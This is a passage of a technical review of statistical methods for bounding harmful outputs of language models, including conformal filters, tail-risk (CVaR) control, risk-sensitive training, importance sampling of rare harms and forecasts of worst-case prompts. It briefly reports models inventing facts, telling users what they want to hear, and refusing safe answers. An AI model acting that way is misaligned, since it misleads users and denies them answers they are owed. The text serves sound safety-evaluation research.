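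In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) draw 20 responses to each prompt and use a second language model to score every claim. A response's score is the product of its claim scores, so one doubtful claim lowers the score of the whole response. The system then chooses at random among the responses above a threshold and an extra option to abstain. In their experiments, the system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses pass the threshold, 31% if five pass, 69% if only one passes, and always if none pass.

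The guarantee limits, in expectation, the share of responses that contain a factual error. It holds without approximation when the system chooses from a fixed number of samples, as in the experiments. If the system instead samples from the model's full distribution of passing responses, the guarantee holds only approximately, and the approximation improves with more calibration samples.

They tested the method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. On the biographies, measured accuracy met the target at every level they tried. They also compared the method with an earlier one that deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. On the mathematics problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete when the target was 60% or higher, while posterior sampling kept more of them complete. On the biographies, an automatic judge scored the deletion method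 higher on average when abstentions were counted, because it rated an edited answer above no answer. A language model produced both the scores and the factual labels, and errors in the labels would weaken the guarantee.

The same samples could probably support a high-confidence guarantee. For a given threshold, each calibration prompt yields a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the system releases a response with an error. Learn then Test can put a limit on the average of these probabilities. Emmenegger and colleagues decided against fixed-sequence testing because it needs a list of thresholds in advance and, as they describe it, new samples for each one. New samples seem unnecessary when the system chooses from stored ones, and a developer could draw up the list from a small separate set of prompts.

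*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents a way to choose among several responses without any threshold, called LARA. The developer uses a small set of prompts to estimate a price λ for harm. For each new prompt, the system draws 20 responses, for example, and releases the one with the highest value of

reward − λ × cost

This applies the trade-off from Safe RLHF at the moment of answering instead of during training. For Llama-3.2-3B with 20 responses, the experiments tried several limits on the average cost:

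| Cost limit τ | Price λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | None works | Not reached |

The tradeoff worsens sharply near −4.5 because the system can only choose among responses the model generates. If all 20 are harmful, it still releases one because LARA cannot abstain.

LARA gives no high-confidence guarantee about harm. One of its theorems includes a confidence level of 1 − δ, but shows only that the estimated penalty weight is probably close to the ideal one. The limits on cost scores are also hard to interpret as levels of acceptable harm. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and +0.8 for a Qwen model because the two models started with different average cost scores. GPT-4o mini's ratings of responses to 1,024 prompts hardly changed between a penalty weight of zero, the calibrated weight and a higher one.

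Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one measure of quality, citing a correlation of 0.73 between its two ratings. They may be right, but then the remaining evidence for the improvement comes from learned cost models. A developer who wanted a guarantee could run the held-out safety test on the whole system, including the 20 draws and the choice among them.

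### What a filter costs and what it saves

A filter makes a system safer by refusing some responses, and how many it refuses depends heavily on how well its score separates good responses from bad ones. On the trivia questions that Wang and colleagues used, their method accepted only 0.4% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B at a 20% error limit. A hospital would gain almost nothing from a system that answers so few questions, even if it meets its limit. The earlier rule accepted 35% of the answers with a measured error rate just under 20%, but it lacks a valid guarantee.

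Abstentions also tend to be concentrated on certain kinds of prompts. If the score is high whenever a patient mentions suicide, those patients will rarely get an answer, even when the model's answer would have been safe. Neither measure of risk includes this harm. A developer can track it by measuring the abstention rate for each type of question. Where no person is available to take over, the developer can also label harmful refusals as unsafe in the calibration data. A stricter threshold may then increase the risk because it produces more refusals, so the developer would need Learn then Test or one of the repaired conformal methods.

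Drawing 20 responses to a prompt takes roughly 20 times as much computation as drawing one, and sometimes requires many more labels. The biography experiment alone produced 13,640 responses, which few hospitals could afford to have clinicians label. With one response per prompt, 1,000 prompts need at most 1,000 labels.

Filtering saves the most work when the limit or the model changes. A clinic that wants a 1% limit instead of 2% can choose a stricter threshold without changing the model, and two clinics can use the same model with different thresholds. If the vendor replaces the model, the developer needs new responses and labels but no training run. A developer who recalibrates often and wants all the guarantees to hold simultaneously still has to divide δ among them.

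A filter can't add good answers that the model doesn't produce. In the LARA experiments, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any method that didn't change the model's weights. A developer can also train a model to be safer and then filter its responses. A model that narrowly failed the safety test may meet the limit on new prompts once the filter blocks its worst responses.

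## Controlling the average harm of the worst responses

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF limit an average cost, and an average can look safe while a small share of responses does serious harm. Suppose that 97% of a model's responses have a cost of −2.5 and the other 3% have a cost of +10. The average is

0.97 × (−2.5) + 0.03 × 10 ≈ −2.1

The safety test would approve this model at a threshold of 0. With 4,000 responses and δ = 10%, the t bound is only about 0.04 above the average. But the worst 5% of responses have an average cost of +5, because three in five of them have a cost of +10 and the rest have a cost of −2.5.

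Training to lower the average harm score can encourage this pattern. Lowering the score of every harmless response by 0.31 reduces the average as much as lowering the scores of the harmful ones from +10 to 0. If rare dangerous responses are hard to fix, training may mostly lower the scores of harmless responses slightly.

### Quantiles and CVaR

One alternative is to limit a quantile. The quantile Q(p), called value-at-risk in finance, is the lowest score that at least a share p of the responses do not exceed. In the example, Q(0.95) is −2.5, so a limit on this quantile would miss every harmful response. Q(0.98) is +10, which reveals the problem, but it would still be +10 if the worst 1% of responses scored +1,000.

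Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages everything beyond a quantile. For the worst share q of responses, it is

CVaR_q = (1/q) · ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from 1 − q to 1

The result depends heavily on q. In the example:

| Worst share q | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | −2.1 |
| 50% | −1.75 |
| 10% | +1.25 |
| 5% | +5 |
| 3% or less | +10 |

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider family called distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, equal weights on the worst share q give CVaR, and putting all the weight on one point gives a single quantile. If the weights never fall as responses get worse, the result is a spectral risk measure, a category that includes CVaR but not a single quantile.

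CVaR adds nothing when responses are labeled only safe (0) or unsafe (1). If 1% of responses are unsafe, the worst 5% includes all of them and has an average label of 0.2, so limiting that average to 0.2 is the same as limiting the unsafe rate to 1%. CVaR becomes useful when harm is graded by severity. A model that causes minor harm (grade 1) in 3% of responses has the same overall average, 0.03, as one that causes severe harm (grade 3) in 1%, but their averages over the worst 1% of responses are 1 and 3.

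CVaR makes the missing zero point of learned costs a more serious problem. In the earlier example of questions about a drug dose and bread, two very different sets of costs fitted the same human comparisons. Suppose model A gives the dangerous dose and the polite answer about bread, while model B gives the correct dose and the rude answer. Model B's average cost is 1 lower under either set. But the higher of the two costs is +3 for A and −1 for B under the first set, and −1 for A and +1 for B under the second. Which model has the worse tail therefore depends on which set is used, even though the human comparisons are the same. A CVaR limit needs a score that means the same thing for every prompt, such as a severity grade.

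### Choosing a filter by its tail risk

Conformal Tail Risk Control applies a CVaR limit to a filter. Like the earlier filters, it leaves the model's weights alone and calibrates a threshold on an automatic harm score. The steps are:

1. Draw several responses to each calibration prompt, and remove those that are poorly written or too similar to others.
2. Have people rate the harm of every remaining response.
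3. For each possible threshold, keep only the responses with a machine score below it.
4. Record the worst human rating among the kept responses, or 0 if none remain, since the system would then decline to answer.
5. Sort these worst ratings across prompts and average the top share q to estimate CVaR.
6. Add a margin for sampling error.
7. Choose the loosest threshold for which the result, and the result at every stricter threshold, is at most α.

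Taking the worst rating in step 4 has two benefits. A looser threshold can only add responses, so the recorded rating never falls as the threshold loosens. The system can also release any kept response, such as the most informative one, because none is rated higher than the recorded rating.

As with the earlier filters, an inaccurate machine score only makes the threshold stricter. However, the method needs far more labels than a filter that uses one response per prompt. With 6,000 calibration prompts and up to 32 responses to each, people might have to rate as many as 192,000 responses.

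Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed system draw responses until one has a machine score below the threshold. Their theorem covers this only if the system also applies the filter from step 1 and stops after the same number of draws as in calibration. Otherwise, the system would eventually answer prompts that calibration counted as refusals.

### How large a margin the tail needs

The main version of the method uses a margin similar to the one in the t test. Its upper bound is

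estimated CVaR + z · s/(q√n)

where n is the number of calibration prompts and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To compute s, the developer raises every rating below the quantile Q(1 − q) to that quantile and takes the standard deviation. The division by q makes the margin large when the developer looks at a small tail. In the opening example, with 4,000 responses and δ = 10%, the margin is about 0.86 for the worst 5%, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary average.

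Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample in the introduction, but their theorem for this margin holds only as n approaches infinity. Like the t bound, the margin can be much too small if the sample contains few of the worst responses.

They compare it with two bounds that hold at any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the difference between the sample and the whole population. As *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) explains, with probability at least 1 − δ the share of scores below any given value differs between the two by at most

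√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 6,000 ratings and δ at 5%, this is 1.75 percentage points. The bound assigns the highest possible rating to the worst 1.75% of the population, which is more than a sixth of the tail if q is 10%. If q is 5%, a sample of fewer than about 740 prompts gives no information, because the bound sets the whole tail to the maximum. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives a CVaR bound from the same inequality and shows that it matches a 2019 bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller.

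The other bound uses the Berk-Jones statistic, which allows less error at the extremes, where a sample estimates the population's quantiles more precisely. For example, by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the highest of 6,000 ratings is at least as high as 99.95% of the population's ratings. The Berk-Jones bound has to hold for all 6,000 sorted ratings at once, so it allows somewhat more error, but still much less than 1.75 percentage points at the top. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) introduces a version that focuses on the tail to bound CVaR more tightly.

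Both bounds are wide partly because they hold for every possible weighting of the quantiles at once. A developer could therefore choose q after seeing the ratings, which the large-sample margin does not allow.

A developer who fixes q beforehand can get a tighter bound that is still valid for any sample size. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for CVaR in 2000, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use for a related problem. It implies that, for any cut-off c and harm score Z,

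CVaR_q ≤ c + E[max(Z − c, 0)]/q

The two sides are equal if c is the quantile Q(1 − q). The right side contains only an ordinary average, so a developer can choose c on separate data and then apply the empirical Bernstein bound from the safety test.

Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1, the worst rating is 0 for 95% of prompts and 0.5 for the other 5%, and q is 10%. The estimated CVaR is 0.25. With δ at 5% and c = 0, the upper bounds are:

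| Method | 1,000 prompts | 6,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample margin | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fixed cut-off with empirical Bernstein | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| DKW | 0.68 | 0.43 |

With a limit of 0.35 and 6,000 prompts, the filter passes under the first two bounds and fails under DKW. With 1,000 prompts, it passes only under the large-sample margin. The fixed cut-off therefore has little downside in a large study, and a hospital worried about rare errors would have good reason to prefer it.

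The 2026 paper uses the formula to adjust the threshold after each round of rated responses. After T rounds, the CVaR of the released responses exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T. The bound applies to all the rounds together, so it does not certify any single threshold. In a toxicity test, a fixed threshold that Chen and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 samples kept CVaR far below the limit, which suggests that it blocked more responses than necessary.

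*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends *Conformal Risk Control* to CVaR, the average loss over the worst cases. It still requires that a stricter filter never increases the loss and that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their filter on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce toxic text. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, generated 40 responses to each prompt. They removed poor and repetitive responses and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the threshold and the other 40% to check it, with a confidence level of 95%. They set limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter or tenth of responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

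The "human" ratings of these responses came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, not from people. The machine scores came from three versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in another data set, so that their scores would disagree with the "human" ratings. The rank correlations between the machine scores and the "human" ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

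All three bounds kept the average CVaR on the checking prompts below the limit. The large-sample margin came closest to the limit, and its advantage over the other two grew as the tail became smaller. It therefore blocked the fewest responses and needed the fewest draws to find one that passed. For a given limit, the number of draws also fell as the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones.

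The experiment provides less evidence about the promised 95% confidence. The researchers ran the large-sample and DKW versions 15 times and the Berk-Jones version only 3 times, and they plotted averages over the runs. The average can be below the limit even if some runs exceed it. Even 15 independent runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 18%, and these runs all used the same 10,000 prompts.

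The statistical argument works for ratings from any source, including a classifier. But the errors of two versions of one classifier are probably more alike than those of a classifier and a doctor. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work when raters disagree, or when a hospital can afford only a few hundred labels.

### Training against the tail

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train the model to produce fewer harmful responses, whereas a filter can only hold them back. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the costs (harm scores) of the new model's responses with those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model before safety training.

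Ideally, the new model's costs would be stochastically smaller than the reference model's (first-order stochastic dominance), meaning that the new model is no more likely to exceed any given cost level. Each of its quantiles is then at or below the reference model's, and so are its average, its CVaR for every q and every other weighted average of its quantiles. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose one measure of risk.

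Two models often fail to satisfy this condition in either direction, because one has a better average and the other a better tail. RAD therefore trains on a weaker quantity:

gap = ∫ w(p) · max(Q_ref(p) − Q_new(p), 0) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Here w(p) is the weight on each quantile, and training requires the gap to be at least κ. To estimate the gap, RAD samples responses, computes the quantiles of their costs and compares them with the reference quantiles. It uses a smoothed version of optimal transport, a way to match two distributions, so that the gap has a usable gradient. Each response earns its usual reward plus a credit for every estimated quantile at or above its cost.

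The gap adds up the new model's improvements at the quantiles where it is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap "does not by itself certify" dominance. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −11 in 97% of cases and +10 in the other 3%. With equal weights, the gap is 0.97 × 11 ≈ 10.7, which meets the κ = 10 that they used. But the average cost of the worst 5% of responses has risen from 0 to +1.6. The gap would be the same if the harmful responses had a cost of +100.

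They prove that the reduction in any weighted risk equals the gap minus the reverse gap, which counts only the quantiles where the new model is worse. In the example, the reduction in the average cost is 10.7 − 0.3 = 10.4. For the worst 5%, it is 4.4 − 6 = −1.6, an increase in risk. They say that the reverse gap typically approaches zero near the end of training, but this can't be confirmed from their main results, which give only the difference between the two gaps.

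### What RAD achieved

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and compared seven weightings with Safe RLHF, with three training runs of each. For Safe RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues set the cost limit at −10 to match κ, because the reference model's average cost was about 0. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's.

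The models were also tested on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. For each prompt, GPT-4o mini compared each model's response with Safe RLHF's and either chose the less harmful one or declared a tie.

| RAD weighting | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Near the 90% quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 97% | 29% | 25% |
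| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The last four weightings rise gradually towards the worst responses. The Wang weighting comes from insurance. The power and exponential versions have the clearest advantage over Safe RLHF on HarmBench. The CVaR version has the highest share of safe responses on BeaverTails, but its lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between its training runs. The equal and single-quantile versions have fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF on average, although the paper describes RAD models as consistently safer than both baselines.

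RAD and Safe RLHF also used different optimisers, which could explain part of any difference between their results. The equally weighted version of RAD helps separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the weighting, because it uses RAD's optimiser without extra weight on the tail. Its share of 92% is close to Safe RLHF's 93%, which suggests that the higher shares in other versions come from the weighting. This conclusion is tentative because the three runs with equal weights varied by about five percentage points.

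Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version reduced the average harm score of the worst tenth of responses but increased the average across all responses. Its responses also scored lower for helpfulness on the learned reward model.

RAD provides no high-confidence guarantee. It enforces κ on costs sampled during training, but it has no δ and does not test the finished model on held-out prompts. A developer could add such a test, using the fixed cut-off to bound the CVaR of responses to new prompts. But Chittepu and colleagues again describe a cost model trained only on comparisons, so an apparent improvement in the tail could partly reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts.

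### One model with an adjustable level of caution

A medical service may need to focus on the worst 1% of responses, while a writing assistant can accept more risk. Earlier risk-averse training required a separate model for each level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes q, the share of worst responses to focus on, as an input, so a developer can change q without retraining.

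They trained Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with q at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at the values in between. With q at 20%, its average safety score over the worst responses was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that level and −2.83 for the original model. The score is the negative of a learned cost, so higher is safer. Like RAD, the method trains the model to reduce tail harm but does not certify the result.

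Liu and colleagues also define the tail differently. They take the worst share of responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Conformal Tail Risk Control and RAD pool all prompts before taking the tail. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an arbitrary offset for a prompt shifts both models' scores equally, so it cancels when the models are compared. But the average can hide a prompt that always gets a terrible answer, because all prompts have the same weight.

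The two papers also label CVaR levels differently. A level of 0.9 means the worst 90% of responses in this paper but the worst 10% in Conformal Tail Risk Control, so a developer who copies a setting from one to the other could control the average harm of far more or far fewer responses than intended.

Liu and colleagues say that no standard procedure exists for choosing q. For medical and legal uses, they recommend restricting users to a range that the developer has validated. Each setting produces different responses and is in effect a different model. To get a high-confidence guarantee for all the settings, a developer would therefore have to offer a fixed list of them, test each one and divide δ among the tests.

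## Bounding harms too rare to appear in a test

A limit on the worst responses still depends on a sample that contains some of them. Some harms are so rare that an ordinary-sized test will almost certainly miss them, but a widely used model may produce them every day.

### Three million prompts without a failure

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe responses is at most one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent prompts without a failure. The same zero-failure formula gave 299 prompts for a limit of 1%. A single unsafe response raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. At one minute per response, a clinician would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to label 3 million responses.

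A limit this low matters because of the scale of use. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each sent one message a week, a model with an unsafe response rate of exactly one in a million would give 1,200 unsafe responses a week. Real use is much heavier. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which would produce about 2,500 unsafe responses a day at the same rate.

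If a model gives about one unsafe response per million prompts, a hospital that uses it to answer 1,000 questions a day would see one about every three years, but showing that the rate is this low takes a very large test. To be 95% confident that a model will average less than one unsafe response over its next N prompts, a developer needs about 3N test prompts without a failure. Covering one year of the hospital's questions would take about 1.1 million.

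A harm can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the model seldom gives the harmful response to a prompt that many people send. Rare responses to a known prompt are easier to study because the developer can run that prompt as often as needed and read the model's probabilities.

### Importance sampling

Take one fixed prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the real model gives response y, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. Plain sampling draws responses from the real model and counts the harmful ones. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which harm is common. It then weights each result by how likely the real model was to produce it. With k draws, the estimate is

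(1/k) · Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

If the proposal produces a response 5,000 times as often as the model does, each occurrence gets a weight p/q of 1/5,000, which corrects the average. The developer can compute this weight because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

In an invented example, the real model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws and the proposal gives one half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful response more common by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 are harmful, and the estimate is

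500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001

The standard error is about 3% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 10 million draws for the same precision, and 1,000 plain draws would contain no harmful response 90% of the time.

### How a few weights ruin the estimate

In practice, proposals favour some harms more than others. Suppose the model can make two dangerous errors, a wrong dose and a missed drug interaction, each with a real probability of 0.00005. The proposal produces the wrong dose in half of its draws but the missed interaction in only one of every 10,000. The weights are then 0.0001 for the wrong dose and 0.5 for the missed interaction.

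In 90% of tests with 1,000 draws, the missed interaction never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true risk. In most of the other tests, it appears once and raises the estimate to 5.5 times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but hardly any single test comes close. When the missed interaction does not appear, the standard error is again about 3%, so it does not reveal that the estimate is only half the true risk.

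If the proposal never misses the interaction, no number of draws from it will show whether the real model does. Developers commonly protect against this by drawing some responses from the real model. If 10% of the draws come from it, no weight can exceed 10, and the developer can compute a valid upper confidence bound. But a harm that the proposal never produces can appear only in the real model's 10%, so ruling it out at a rate of one in a million still takes about 3 million draws from the real model, or 30 million in total. Importance sampling can therefore reduce the number of draws needed to measure known kinds of harm, but ruling out unknown kinds still takes many.

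### Tail risks in five open models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a given prompt, as judged by an automatic grader. They sampled from a proposal distribution that blends the original model with a version altered to give harmful responses more often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the original, which makes the importance weights more uneven. They therefore used a tenth of the prompts to look for the settings that bring the proposal closest to an ideal one, which would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model.

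For comparison, they drew 10,000 ordinary responses to each of 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The table shows how often the models' most predictable response was harmful, and how often at least one of the 10,000 was.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with a harmful response, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
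| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per prompt would have missed most of these. The percentages in the last column also depend on the grader being very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would cause about 63% of the requests to be flagged.

With 1,000 draws from the proposal, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. They also tested two models on sets of 20 harmless but leading questions, measuring how often the models invented facts or told users what they wanted to hear. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size,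 and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour. Invented facts are a more likely concern for a hospital than replies to openly harmful requests.

The accuracy of the estimates for much rarer harms is unknown, because the comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm. Even one harmful response in 10,000 is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimate of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling. It could mean either that harm is almost impossible or that the proposal missed the most common form of harm.

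Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of harm rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but plain sampling supported the general pattern. In a test of 100 requests, with 100 responses sampled for each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

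The method needs access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents a model would need the vendor's help. The experiments covered only models that don't reason before answering, and only single exchanges, while a patient's conversation can run to many messages.

### An exact lower bound for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that such estimates have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. They compute a lower bound on the probability of harm that is guaranteed to be correct for the tested model, prompt and harm label.

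All possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. If a search finds one harmful response with probability 3 in 10,000 and another with probability 1 in 10,000, the total probability of harm is at least 4 in 10,000. This lower bound has no δ because it involves no sampling error. The search favours branches that look both likely and harmful. If it misses harmful responses, the bound is weaker but still true.

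Once part of a response is harmful, the method counts every possible continuation as harmful too. This suits dangerous instructions better than medical advice, where an answer might mention a wrong dose to correct it. In several experiments, the harm label came from a short list of forbidden words, so even a refusal that contained one would count as harmful. The second stage of the printed pseudocode leaves a harmful response in the tree after counting it, so a later pass could count it again and make the bound too high. This is probably a slip, but code that copied it would lose the guarantee.

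Nazeri and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4, and limited the search to 1,000 tokens per experiment. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound reached 1.3 in a million. For one prompt to Phi-4, it never exceeded about 3 in 100 trillion. The true probabilities are unknown, so we can't tell how tight these bounds are.

The only upper bounds they report come from plain sampling with the same number of tokens, and they are too loose to be useful. For the same two prompts, they are about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B and 25% to 28% for Phi-4. The formula implies that these bounds rest on only about 35 responses for Llama and 11 to 13 for Phi-4. The Llama bounds therefore allow any probability between 1.3 in a million and 10%, which differ by a factor of about 75,000. Larger samples would lower the upper bound, but reaching one in a million for a single prompt would again take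 about 3 million responses without a failure.

A lower bound can refute a safety claim but cannot establish one. If a vendor claimed that Llama-3.2-3B responds harmfully to that prompt less than once in a million times, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million would disprove it. The tiny bound for Phi-4 does not show that the model is safe, because a true probability of 10% would also satisfy it. Refuting a claim that harm never happens hardly requires a search, because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero unless the software restricts which tokens it can draw.

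The bound is less informative about the overall rate of harm, which also depends on how often people send the prompt. If the prompt makes up one in a thousand of all prompts, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million for that prompt shows only that the overall rate is at least 1.3 in a billion.

Adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses in the same tree and subtracting the total from 1 could also give an exact upper bound on the probability of harm. If a model gives the same harmless refusal 99.9% of the time, the probability of harm is at most 0.1%. A limit of one in a million would require finding harmless responses that account for 99.9999% of the probability. This might be possible for a fixed refusal, but open-ended answers vary too much.

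### Forecasting the worst prompt

Knowing the exact risk of every test prompt would still leave uncertainty about prompts outside the test. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 random prompts and somehow learns that each has zero probability of a harmful response. With 95% confidence, the developer can say only that at most about 0.3% of users' prompts carry any risk, and those prompts might get a harmful response every time. Any stronger claim needs an assumption about how risk varies between prompts.

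Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take their assumption from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that it produces a particular harmful behaviour and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. For high scores, it implies a straight line:

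ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score at which the line reaches ln(1/n).

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

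| Number of prompts | Forecast probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts had a probability of at least 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for a million prompts would be 0.13%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

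### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used several of Anthropic's Claude models and 100,000 generated requests for dangerous information about each of 19 substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of harm among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

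The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one response is harmful when the model answers each of n prompts once. This probability can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of harm will produce at least one harmful response 63% of the time. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

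Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging many responses. But a harmful response can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and checked each for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, so few samples can't measure probabilities far below 1%, where the errors could be largest. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could cover this range.

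### Why a forecast is not a guarantee

The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, whereas an upper confidence bound with δ = 5% would be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, so a developer doesn't know how large a margin to add to the forecasts to meet that 5% limit.

Any margin would also depend on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 concerns a drug interaction that the model always gets wrong. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt. In the other 99% of tests, the ten highest scores contain no sign of the problem, so the line does not account for it.

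The experiments checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. One day of 2.5 billion messages is 2.5 million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but they have not tested it there, and they assume that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts.

Angell and colleagues tried a forecast that doesn't need the straight line. If a share F of test prompts has a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n future prompts exceeds τ is

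1 − Fⁿ

They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risks of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. Rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which would have made this an easy test. The formula also fails when dangerous prompts are too rare to appear in the test. If no test prompt exceeds τ, F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of future prompts.

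A high forecast can still justify more testing or a stricter filter before release. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest probability among real prompts after release and updating the forecast as more arrive. A developer could then notice if the highest risks start to rise faster than originally forecast.

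## Correcting for errors in the grader

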